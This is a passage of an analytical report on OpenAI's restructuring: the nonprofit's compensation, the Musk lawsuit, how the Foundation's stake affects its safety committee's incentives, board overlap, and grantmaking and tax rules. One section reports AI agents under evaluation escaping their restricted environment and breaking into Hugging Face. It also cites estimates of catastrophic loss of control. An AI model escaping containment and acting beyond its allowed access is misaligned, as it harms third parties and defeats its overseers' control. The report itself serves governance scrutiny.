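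Their disagreement concerned the first plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control completely. In the final version, it gave up day-to-day authority over the business but kept the power to appoint directors and halt releases. thezvi is angry about the money but writes that these powers, if they hold up, matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits. A reader who agrees could accept a large financial loss if the nonprofit kept them. But the nonprofit already had control before the exchange, so it's odd to count the remaining powers as a gain.

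### What the attorneys general found

thezvi writes that both attorneys general found the nonprofit's compensation adequate. Their published documents don't go that far. Bonta relied on OpenAI's own statement that the deal was fair, and according to thezvi's summary of the memorandum he reserved all his rights. If that statement turned out to be false, he could presumably act.

The Delaware Department of Justice lists eight commitments that Jennings obtained in return for not objecting. The closest to a financial term is the nonprofit's access to OpenAI's research, models and staff. The comparison above leaves out this access, which has some value but surely not enough to make up a difference of $100 billion.

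Jennings's adviser, Moelis & Company, may have privately concluded that the exchange was fair, or it may have found a shortfall that she considered worth accepting for the sake of control and safety. Her announcement is consistent with either possibility.

### Evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. In a January 2026 order published by FindLaw, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial.

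The best-known number from the case is the $79 billion to $134 billion in damages that Musk sought, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation to Musk's contributions, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Says OpenAI and Microsoft Owe Him Up to $134 Billion*, and assigned the rest of the claim to Microsoft's gains. These figures are little help in judging the exchange, because Wazzan was estimating what Musk's early help had produced, not comparing the nonprofit's old rights with its new shares.

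In an April 2026 filing, OpenAI (2026) objected that Musk had first demanded more than $100 billion from the nonprofit and then replaced that demand just before the trial. He now wanted the money to go to the OpenAI charity.

The trial produced a direct dispute over fairness. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said the nonprofit had given up significant value in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 recapitalization. He said it had not adequately evaluated what it received in return in either case. His opinion rested on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. If he is right about 2023, the rights the nonprofit exchanged in 2025 had already lost some of their value.

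A lawyer for Microsoft replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. The lawyer's question doesn't address whether the deal was fair, because the nonprofit could hold a stake that large and still have received too little for the profit rights it gave up.

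John Coates, a Harvard law professor called by OpenAI, disputed that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly. He said some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). That is a fair criticism of Schizer, whose argument was about how the board had made its decision. But press accounts of the testimony don't mention either expert valuing the old rights.

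When asked in a deposition whether OpenAI was really worth $500 billion, Altman called that figure the price between a willing buyer and a willing seller and said he wouldn't argue with it. He didn't say what the price would have been with the caps still in place.

On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late under a three-year limit, and it did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*). An appeal would probably begin with the time limit, so a court may never have to decide what the nonprofit's old profit rights were worth.

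## How the terms bear on the Foundation's oversight of OpenAI

At the end of 2025, a safety decision that cut OpenAI Group's share price by 5 percent would have cost the OpenAI Foundation about $9 billion. A committee of the Foundation's board can make such decisions, so the terms give the committee a financial incentive to avoid them. Most of that incentive comes from the ordinary shares, not the warrant. There are rules meant to keep money out of safety decisions, and no public evidence shows that money has influenced one. The committee's chair has testified that the committee formally requested two delays, but the published testimony doesn't give their dates or reasons.

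### What a fall in the share price costs

A 5 percent fall in the share price would take $7.0 billion off the $140.2 billion of equity that EconoTimes reported for the end of 2025.

If the share price falls 5 percent, the warrant loses more than 5 percent of its value, because the strike price stays fixed while the share price moves further below it. At 50 percent volatility, the option-pricing model gives a value of 36.3 cents for a warrant on a $1 share with a $10 strike. If the share falls to 95 cents, the warrant falls to 33.7 cents, a loss of 7.4 percent. The same percentage loss on the warrant's year-end value of $26.8 billion would be $2.0 billion.

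The Foundation's total loss is therefore $9.0 billion, or 5.4 percent of its $167 billion. This changes only slightly with the assumed volatility, as the warrant's part of the loss is $2.4 billion at 40 percent volatility and $1.6 billion at 70 percent. At the autumn 2026 share price, the same 5 percent fall would reduce the value of the stake by about $14 billion and the warrant by almost $5 billion.

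The nonprofit's old profit rights exposed it to larger losses than the current terms do. Under the same model, if the profit caps had stayed at $272 billion, a 5 percent fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the nonprofit about $25 billion, because it owned all the profit above the caps. The old rights therefore gave the nonprofit a stronger financial reason to favour growth, though some critics think it should have kept them.

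The Foundation's financial exposure to OpenAI was easier to ignore under its old rights, because nobody published a value for them. The Foundation now reports a value for its holdings in its tax filing, and a stock market listing would give its directors a new price every trading day.

### Why the warrant gains from uncertainty

Because wider expected price swings make a warrant more valuable, the Foundation's warrant rises in value when OpenAI Group's future becomes less certain, even if the current share price stays the same. The table applies the model to the year-end figures.

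| Change | Stake | Warrant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price falls 5% | −$7.0 billion | −$2.0 billion | −$9.0 billion |
| Volatility rises from 50% to 60% | 0 | +$10.9 billion | +$10.9 billion |
| Both of the above | −$7.0 billion | +$8.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Volatility falls from 50% to 40% | 0 | −$11.3 billion | −$11.3 billion |

A rise in volatility from 50 to 60 percent adds about 40 percent to the warrant's value. If a riskier strategy caused that rise and also cut the share price by 5 percent, investors who held only ordinary shares would lose 5 percent, while the Foundation's stake and warrant together would be worth slightly more on paper. The last row is just as awkward for a safety overseer, because the Foundation's holdings would be worth $11 billion less if OpenAI became steadier and more predictable without losing any value.

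But a single release can't change volatility by ten points, because the model uses average volatility over 15 years. That would take a lasting change in how OpenAI does business. Suppose one risky release has an even chance of raising or lowering the share price by 30 percent. This would add only about $0.7 billion to the warrant's value. If the release also lowered the expected share price by more than 0.4 percent, the Foundation would lose money on average.

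The incentive to take risks therefore matters more for OpenAI's long-term strategy than for the release decisions that come before the safety committee. It would affect choices such as how much to borrow for data centres or stake on a single line of research. OpenAI Group's board, whose members the Foundation appoints, makes those decisions.

### What one delayed release would cost

Suppose the committee holds back a new model for safety reasons and OpenAI Group's value falls by 5 percent. This would be an expensive delay, since a company growing 22 percent a year would lose about that much if its whole business fell three months behind. Delaying one product by a few weeks would normally cost far less.

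At year-end values, the company would be worth $27 billion less, and the Foundation's stake and warrant would together lose $9 billion. That loss is more than 200 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025. But the Foundation wouldn't have to cancel any grants. It would still hold about $158 billion, and in March 2026 it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year.

The delay's benefit to the mission depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose the model has a 1 percent chance of enabling cyberattacks that do $1 trillion of damage to people outside OpenAI. If a delay gives engineers time to remove the danger, it prevents $10 billion of harm on average. A charity with a mission to benefit all of humanity should count all of that harm, while an investor interested only in the share price would count little of it, because most of the damage would fall on other people.

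The real gain could be smaller. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model in the same month, the attacks might happen anyway. People who would have used the new model for medicine or research also lose something by waiting.

The Foundation has a financial reason to want OpenAI to avoid serious accidents, which would bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so its financial interest doesn't always favour a quick release. This incentive is weakest for the worst accidents, because a shareholder can't lose more than the value of its shares, however much harm the company does to everyone else.

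For the largest risks, the possible gain to the mission far exceeds the financial loss. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that most people could die if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligent systems.

Suppose that losing control would kill half the world's population, and that one delay lowered the risk over the next year from 4 percent to 3.9 percent. The delay would save about four million lives on average. To save as many lives with $9 billion in grants, the Foundation would have to save one for every $2,250 it spent. Christiano calls his estimates subjective, and nobody knows how much one delay would reduce the risk, but even a small reduction could justify losing $9 billion.

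### Does the tenfold trigger reward speed?

Not For Private Gain objected to the warrant in November 2025. The group argued that a payment triggered by a tenfold rise within 15 years gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better. It worried that this could bias the safety committee's decisions about releasing models.

The objection is weak if the share price counts only at expiration, as OpenAI describes. A delay would then not reduce what the Foundation receives from the warrant, provided OpenAI catches up by 2040, and reaching the threshold early would not increase it.

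A delay would still matter if OpenAI never caught up. Suppose the share price would otherwise grow 18 percent a year and end at 12 times its closing level. If OpenAI permanently lost six months of that growth, the price would end at 11 times. The payoff from a warrant covering 14 percent of the company would fall by almost half, from about $138 billion to $72 billion, and the Foundation's original shares would be worth about $124 billion less, ignoring dilution. Both losses come from the lower final price, so the incentive is to maximise growth over the whole period rather than early growth.

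The objection is stronger if the critics are right that the price only has to rise tenfold at some point within the 15 years. The Foundation would then gain from a brief surge even if the price later collapsed, and a release that excited investors for a few months could be enough. In the pricing model, the price has about a 10 percent chance of reaching that level at some point and a 3 percent chance of being above it at the end. But once the price had crossed the threshold and secured the payment, the warrant would give the Foundation less reason to hurry.

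On either reading, the warrant is also too small to be the main source of pressure. It made up 16 percent of the Foundation's wealth at the end of 2025 and accounts for 22 percent of the loss in the 5 percent example. If it is an ordinary call option, each share it covers adds at most one dollar to the Foundation's loss when the share price falls by a dollar. The stake has 26 shares for every 14 under the warrant, so the warrant could then account for at most 35 percent of the loss. At the top of the estimated range, where the warrant covers 24 percent of the company, the limit is just under half.

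A block grant of free shares would be more dangerous near the end of the term. If it covered 9 percent of the company, the central estimate, the shares would be worth almost $500 billion at the threshold. If the share price were just below that threshold in September 2040, a committee considering a delay would know that a price change of a few percent could determine whether the Foundation received them.

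Not For Private Gain is right that the terms create a financial reason to avoid delays, but it blames the warrant when most of the incentive comes from the shares. Cancelling the warrant would still leave $7 billion of the $9 billion loss. To remove the incentive, the Foundation would have to sell most of its shares or give the committee's decisions to people who aren't responsible for the Foundation's wealth.

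### The mission-only rule

OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation bars directors from weighing the $9 billion when they decide a safety question. The memorandum with the California Attorney General describes a provision that requires them to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues," and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." The rule covers the company's board and the members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee when they act in that role. The Foundation is a stockholder, so the plain wording excludes its interests as well as Microsoft's.

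Directors could still consider money as part of the mission, since OpenAI argues that the company's success helps the nonprofit pursue it. Taylor wrote at the closing that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." A Foundation spokesperson also said that the holdings will support the mission, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). A director who accepts this could reason that a $9 billion loss is a loss to humanity, and that the rule therefore allows directors to consider it.

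That reasoning would defeat the purpose of the rule, but the published wording doesn't clearly exclude it. The better answer is that the Foundation can't spend its money fast enough for the loss to matter much, since its last $9 billion might not reach anyone for decades. A director who cares only about the mission should count that money, but at much less than its face value.

The rule also applies only to questions that someone has classified as safety or security. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets those words. Halting a dangerous model is clearly covered, but the timing of a product launch, the computing power set aside for safety research or the terms of a military contract could count as business decisions. Directors may weigh profit in business decisions, so a financial incentive could affect how they classify a question before it reaches the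 committee. In its November 2025 statement, the group also regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission may conflict.

### What the committee can do

The memorandum authorizes the committee to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems." The committee can do this even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

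The committee also has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group sets out this right, and the committee's wider authority comes from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. Neither document is public, but OpenAI must give the attorney general the contract and any material amendments to it. The Foundation must also give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority.

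The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, though he may observe its meetings and receives the same information as its members. He owes no duty to the company's stockholders, so he can oppose a release without having to justify it to them. The memorandum does not bar the committee's other members from the company's board, and in early September 2026 every Foundation director except Kolter sat on it.

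The attorneys general could act if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because its members owe their duties to a charity. To prove that this had happened, they would need to know the committee's reasons. Not For Private Gain has suggested that the attorneys general require the committee to write down its reasons when it makes each important decision. Without such records, a decision made for money could look the same as an honest misjudgment of risk.

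The committee may also lack the staff to use its powers well. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors who review the work of thousands of full-time employees.

The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to provide, free of charge, the staff, research access and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A lack of staff would therefore reflect the board's priorities rather than its bargaining position. Borrowed staff would be employees of the company they were helping to oversee, however, so the Foundation would do better to hire some of its own.

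Taylor's trial testimony suggests that he does not see oversight as the Foundation's main work. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about research, so the remark may mean less than it seems to. The description is still odd, because a Foundation committee can overrule the company on safety.

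### Nearly the same people on both boards

OpenAI says it put the same directors on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance." Shared directors know the company well, and two boards with different members could issue conflicting instructions during a crisis. But the Foundation then depends on these shared directors to oversee decisions they may have helped make.

According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. If that is accurate, the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors adds little independent control. Not For Private Gain similarly argues that if most directors put the company first, the appointment power that comes with the Foundation's Class N stock would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

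The mission-only rule reduces the problem for safety decisions, because a director has the same duty in both roles, but the duties differ on everything else. A director who approves a funding round in one meeting may find it hard to set that round aside in the next, when reviewing a model whose delay could jeopardize it.

OpenAI agreed to give shared directors yearly training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The training may help directors recognise a conflict, but it can't remove one. It's also strange for a company officer to teach the Foundation's directors how to be independent of the company.

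### What the directors themselves stand to gain

The Foundation, not its directors, would bear the $9 billion loss. The directors can't pay themselves its assets, and none of them becomes poorer when the stake falls in value. This is a good reason not to treat the Foundation's incentive as a personal one. A charity's director feels far less pressure from the share price than a fund manager whose bonus depended on it would.

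Directors may still care about the Foundation's size, because people who run an institution usually want it to stay important. 凤凰网 reports that the Foundation's holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation.

Some directors also have business interests of their own. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors in early September 2026 with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

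- Altman has investments in companies that supply or work with OpenAI, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer.
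- Robin Vince runs the bank BNY, also a customer.

Not all of these interests favour speed. A bank wants better models, but it could also lose a lot if a model helps criminals break into banks. Investments in energy and data centres are more clearly tied to OpenAI's growth, because OpenAI would need less of both if it trained and ran fewer models.

OpenAI agreed that most of the company's directors would be independent, meaning they have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But OpenAI Group's board decides who meets that standard. It could classify every director except Altman as independent, since he is the only one who works for the company.

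### Did a second separate director arrive by October 2026?

In the California memorandum, OpenAI committed to having "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, the committee's chair, serve only on the Foundation's board. The deadline was 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization.

The first appointments after the closing did not make the Foundation's board more separate from the company's. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that Vélez and Vince were joining OpenAI's boards in July, and both took seats on the Foundation's board and the company's. In early September, Not For Private Gain still found no second director who served only the Foundation.

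Christiano's appointment followed on 9 September. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reported that he was joining the Foundation's board and its safety committee. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training AI models. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether an AI model is dangerous.

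Christiano wrote that he was joining "the OpenAI nonprofit board" and didn't mention a seat on OpenAI Group's board. If he doesn't have one, the Foundation now has two directors with no role at OpenAI Group, which is how most readers would understand the promise.

Christiano may still not satisfy the memorandum's exact wording. It dates from October 2025 and refers to a "current" director, but he joined eleven months later. OpenAI's summary says that a second Foundation director will "transition" to serving only the Foundation, which also suggests that an existing director would give up a company seat. On a looser reading, "current" means anyone on the board when the deadline arrived.

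It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had met the letter of the promise by October 2026, but it had probably met the purpose, which matters more here. A newcomer with no part in the company's past decisions should be more independent than a director who has just left its board, and Christiano knows more about AI risk than most directors of any company. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which makes him an unlikely choice for a committee meant to approve everything.

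### Releases the committee has delayed

The best evidence of the committee at work is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." On many other occasions, he said, it asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

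The testimony, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, doesn't identify the models or give the dates, lengths or reasons for the delays. The committee's authority dates from September 2024, so one or both formal requests could have come before the Foundation owned any shares. No delay the committee ordered can be firmly dated to after the closing.

Even two recent delays would tell us little about whether the financial incentive affects the committee's decisions, because a committee influenced by money would still order delays that cost almost nothing and hesitate only over expensive ones. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee never asked for an expensive delay. An outsider would need to know how many releases the committee reviewed and what each delay was expected to cost to tell which explanation is right.

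The release of Astra in September 2026 is a harder case. OpenAI had concluded that the model's cyberattack capabilities were critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which sets the rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025 and that the framework contained no safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI had promised to add some and listed the protections it was using for Astra in the meantime.

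According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. It therefore presumably allowed this one. OpenAI was in early talks that month about a funding round at more than $1.2 trillion, so a delay would have been expensive and badly timed, which created an incentive to allow the release. But the committee may have judged the protections good enough, and the timing isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

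In August, before the release, OpenAI paused many of Astra's training and evaluation runs until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI announced the pause as the company's own decision. The pause shows that OpenAI sometimes accepts delay despite commercial pressure, but it isn't evidence that the committee intervened.

### The Hugging Face incident

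The pause followed a serious failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 700 AI agents it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI staff had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain treats the incident as a reason to doubt that the company was following the mission-only rule.

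The Foundation's wealth is a poor explanation for these mistakes. Pausing an internal test for a week would hardly have affected the share price. Employees made the decisions, and nobody has shown that the committee knew about them in time to object. If the committee didn't know in time, it lacked information, and more staff and faster reporting could fix that even if the Foundation kept all its shares.

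OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. According to Sizov, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents by the time Christiano joined.

The planned stock market listing could provide better evidence. Investors would react to each announced delay, so anyone could estimate how much the delay cost the Foundation. If the committee published its decisions, outsiders could then check whether it still ordered delays when they were expensive.

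## Turning the shares into charitable spending

The OpenAI Foundation can spend almost none of its $167 billion until it turns shares into cash. It approved about $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026, but it has not said in its announcements how it raised the money. The law sets no minimum for its yearly spending because it counts as a public charity. So the amount and timing of its giving depend mostly on how quickly its board chooses to sell shares.

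### Where cash could come from

The filing's two figures, for equity and share rights, add up to the full $167 billion, so any cash the Foundation held at the end of 2025 was too small to show. No stock exchange lists the shares yet, and the warrant pays nothing before October 2040. The table uses the autumn share price to show what raising $1 billion in 2026 would take from each possible source.

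| Source | What raising $1 billion would take |
|---|---|
| Selling shares | About 0.4% of the Foundation's shares, and a willing buyer |
| Dividends | About $4.5 billion paid to all shareholders, since the Foundation owns about 22% |
| Borrowing | Shares pledged as security, yearly interest, and another source of cash to repay the loan |
| A gift from OpenAI Group | $1 billion of the company's cash |

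Dividends are unlikely for years because OpenAI Group loses billions of dollars a quarter and needs investors' money to cover its costs. If the Foundation borrowed against its shares, it would still need cash to repay the loan later, and the lender could demand early repayment or seize shares if the price fell sharply.

A gift from OpenAI Group would cost the Foundation much less than the amount it received. If the company gave it $1 billion, the company would be worth $1 billion less, and the Foundation's own shares would bear about $220 million of that loss. The other shareholders would bear the rest and might object, though a public benefit corporation can defend such a gift more easily than an ordinary company can.

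Selling shares is already possible without a stock market listing. In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at an $852 billion valuation, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. That month, *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Thrive, a large OpenAI investor, was selling part of its stake. The Foundation could in principle also sell shares to the company or to another investor.

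### How the Foundation paid for its grants

The nonprofit almost certainly needed outside money for its 2025 grants. It began that year with net assets of $14.0 million and awarded about $41 million. Its 2024 tax return shows only $4,433 in donations and about $690,000 in investment income for 2024. Unless it left most of the 2025 grants unpaid at the end of the year, it must have gotten at least $25 million from other sources.

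The company is the most likely source of the money for the 2025 grants. Nearly all of them came from the $50 million People-First AI Fund, which Taylor described on the day of the closing as already under way. OpenAI had therefore promised the money before the Foundation owned any shares to sell.

It is harder to tell where the money for the 2026 grants came from. The Foundation has paid out hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which summarized The New York Times' report. OpenAI Group had more than $20 billion in cash at the start of the year, so it could have given or lent the Foundation the money. The Foundation could also have sold shares.

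A $500 million share sale would not show up in the Foundation's published ownership figures. At the March 2026 price, those shares would have been about 0.06 percent of the company, far less than the uncertainty in estimates of the Foundation's stake.

The Foundation's tax return for 2026 should help, because the form separates donations from gains on the sale of assets. Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, so the 2026 return may not be ready until November 2027 if it takes as long. OpenAI Group's listing documents may come sooner, and such documents normally have to disclose large transactions with a controlling shareholder.

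### Are there limits on selling?

OpenAI has restricted how much stock its employees can sell. In October 2025 it organized a $6.6 billion sale in which more than 600 current and former employees could each sell up to $30 million of shares they had held for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*.

The $30 million cap and two-year holding period were rules for employees, and no published term applies them to the Foundation. Similar rules would almost stop the Foundation from selling. The cap would be about a hundredth of a percent of its stake, and a holding period that began at the recapitalization would last until October 2027.

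Private companies often reserve the right to block a share sale or to buy the shares themselves first. If OpenAI Group has such a right, its directors, whom the Foundation appoints, would decide whether to use it. The notices the Foundation must give the California Attorney General don't cover an ordinary share sale that leaves the Foundation in control of OpenAI Group.

A listing would create a much larger market for the shares, but the banks that manage a listing usually ask the main shareholders not to sell for about six months. If OpenAI Group listed in the first half of 2027, the Foundation might have to wait until late that year to sell.

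After that, US securities rules limit how much a controlling shareholder can sell on the market without registering the sale. In any three-month period, the shareholder can sell up to 1 percent of the shares in the class or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is larger. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1 percent of the company is $12.5 billion, so the Foundation could raise tens of billions of dollars a year if buyers wanted the shares.

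### Promises and payments

The Foundation's largest promise is to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and AI resilience, but it has not set a date. When the Chronicle of Philanthropy asked for a timeline in January 2026, OpenAI declined to give one. The $25 billion equalled 19 percent of the value of the Foundation's stake at closing, and about 9 percent at the autumn 2026 share price.

| Period | Grants |
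|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.6 million |
| 2024 | $7.6 million |
| 2025 | about $41 million |
| Eight months of 2026 | about $1 billion approved, of which hundreds of millions paid |

The growth is fast. In March 2026, Taylor set a target of at least $1 billion over the following year. The Foundation had approved that much by early December, about four months ahead of schedule. It has paid out less, which is normal because large research grants are usually paid in instalments over several years.

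The Foundation is still approving money slowly compared with its $25 billion commitment. It approved $1 billion in eight months, or about $1.5 billion a year. At that rate, approving $25 billion would take almost 17 years, and longer once you exclude money for jobs programmes and community groups that the commitment doesn't cover.

Critics thought the first grants were far too small. In January, Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation in California, called them "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in the Chronicle. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced its plans for 2026, so the criticism applies less well now.

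The slow start is partly due to a lack of staff. The nonprofit reported one employee in 2024 and made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. It still had no chief executive in September. In a recruitment notice, the OpenAI Foundation described its team as small and advertised more than 20 roles, including one to build its grantmaking systems.

### What the money is for

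The Foundation has not published how it divides the $1 billion, but Taylor's March announcement lists four purposes.

The Foundation's first focus is life sciences, where it plans to fund research on Alzheimer's disease, including earlier detection and new uses for approved drugs. It also plans to pay for open health datasets and for work on other deadly diseases that receive too little funding. Jacob Trefethen, who runs this programme, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving.

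AI resilience has three initial parts. One supports research on how AI affects children and young people. Another pays for better detection and prevention of natural and AI-enabled biological threats. The third covers independent testing of AI models, industry standards and basic safety research. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the programme.

The third purpose is helping workers and the economy adjust to AI, and the fourth is supporting community organisations. The fourth includes the People-First AI Fund, which awarded $40.5 million to 208 organisations in December 2025 and $9.5 million in a second round, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The Foundation has committed another $50 million to the fund for 2026, about 5 percent of its $1 billion target.

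Not For Private Gain calls these purposes consistent with the mission but raises the concern that the Foundation may pay for things the company would otherwise have funded. Its example is RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. The OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner in June 2026, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from company budgets.

If the Foundation pays $100 million for a programme that OpenAI Group would have funded anyway, the company saves $100 million. The Foundation gets back about $22 million of that through the value of its shares, and the remaining $78 million is in effect a gift from a charity to Microsoft, employees and other investors. There is no such transfer if the company would not have funded the programme, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it would have.

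### Why no 5 percent payout applies

US tax law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company, and it must spend about 5 percent of its investment assets on charitable purposes each year, a minimum that doesn't apply to public charities. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation claims public charity status, and OpenAI classified the nonprofit the same way in its 2024 return.

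After the recapitalization, some commentators speculated that the nonprofit had become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar at UCLA Law's centre on nonprofits, concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. She also has concerns about some of the rules that apply to both kinds of charity.

A charity that isn't a church, school or hospital most commonly qualifies as a public charity through the public support test, and the Foundation may well do the same. The test covers five years of donations, government grants and investment income. At least a third must come from the public or the government, or at least a tenth if the charity can show in other ways that it serves and answers to the public. One donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the total.

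The test ignores gains from selling shares or other investments, so a charity can own shares worth $167 billion and sell them at a large profit without failing it. But dividends count as investment income, and a large gift from one company counts mostly as private support.

Suppose small donors give the Foundation $50 million over five years, and it raises another $1 billion in one of these ways:

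| Source of the $1 billion | Public share of support |
|---|---|
| Selling shares or borrowing | 100% |
| A gift from OpenAI Group | 6.8% |
| Dividends | 4.8% |

The last two results are below even the lower threshold of 10 percent. If the Foundation relies on this test, it has a good reason to fund grants by selling shares instead of asking the company for money, because the nonprofit receives so little from ordinary donors that even fairly small company gifts could be a problem.

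### How much 5 percent would be

Spending five percent of $167 billion each year would come to $8.35 billion annually. That is more than five times the Foundation's 2026 pace of approvals and more than 16 times what Trefethen oversaw in his previous job.

The asset value used under the rule could be different. The rule uses the average value of a foundation's assets over the year, so the amount would rise and fall with OpenAI Group's share price. Assets that a foundation uses directly in its charitable work don't count. It's unclear how a valuer would treat a warrant that can't produce cash until 2040.

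| Base | 5 percent |
|---|---|
| Shares only, end of 2025 ($140.2 billion) | $7.0 billion |
| Shares and warrant, end of 2025 ($167 billion) | $8.35 billion |
| Shares only, autumn 2026 (about $275 billion) | $13.8 billion |
| Shares and warrant, autumn 2026 (about $345 billion) | $17.3 billion |

The autumn 2026 figures depend on the price in a funding round that OpenAI had trouble filling. A payout rule based on such prices could force the Foundation to sell more shares just after a high valuation, when fewer investors might be willing to pay that price.

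Not For Private Gain makes the same comparison with a stake of roughly $200 billion, of which $1 billion a year is half a percent. The group finds this low rate of spending surprising given OpenAI's own expectations. Altman said in 2026 that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of that year. If he is right, a charity whose mission is to make AGI benefit everyone would have reason to spend quickly.

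### What private foundation status would bring

If the OpenAI Foundation were reclassified as a private foundation, it would also face a limit on how much of a business it can own. That limit would probably matter more than the payout rule, because the Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC.

A private foundation can generally hold up to 20 percent of a company's voting stock, minus whatever insiders such as its directors and major donors hold, according to Longterm Wiki's *Excess Business Holdings of Private Foundation*, which summarizes IRS guidance. The limit rises to 35 percent if unrelated people effectively control the company. A holding of no more than 2 percent is allowed in any case.

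The Foundation appears to be only slightly over the 20 percent limit, with about 22 percent of OpenAI Group. It could get down to the limit by selling about $26 billion of shares. The 35 percent exception wouldn't help, because the Foundation itself controls the company.

But tax regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors. The Foundation's Class N shares appoint the whole board, so on that measure it holds 100 percent of the voting stock. Selling ordinary shares would not change this. To comply, the Foundation would have to give up most of its power over who runs OpenAI Group, or pay a tax that starts at 10 percent of the value of the excess holdings.

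The rules exempt businesses closely related to a foundation's purpose. The Foundation could argue that OpenAI Group qualifies as part of its charitable work because the two have the same mission. An obvious objection is that outside investors own more than three-quarters of the business and expect a profit from it.

Reclassification would also have smaller effects. Private foundations pay a 1.39 percent tax on investment income, including gains from selling shares. On sales of $8.35 billion, the tax would be at most about $116 million, which the Foundation could easily afford. Strict rules against dealings with insiders might prevent it from selling shares back to OpenAI Group.

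Asking for private foundation status is therefore risky for critics who want the Foundation to spend more. That status would require a minimum payout but could end the nonprofit's control of the company, which many of these critics fought to keep. The board could instead adopt a 5 percent payout without changing the Foundation's tax status.

### The case for selling early

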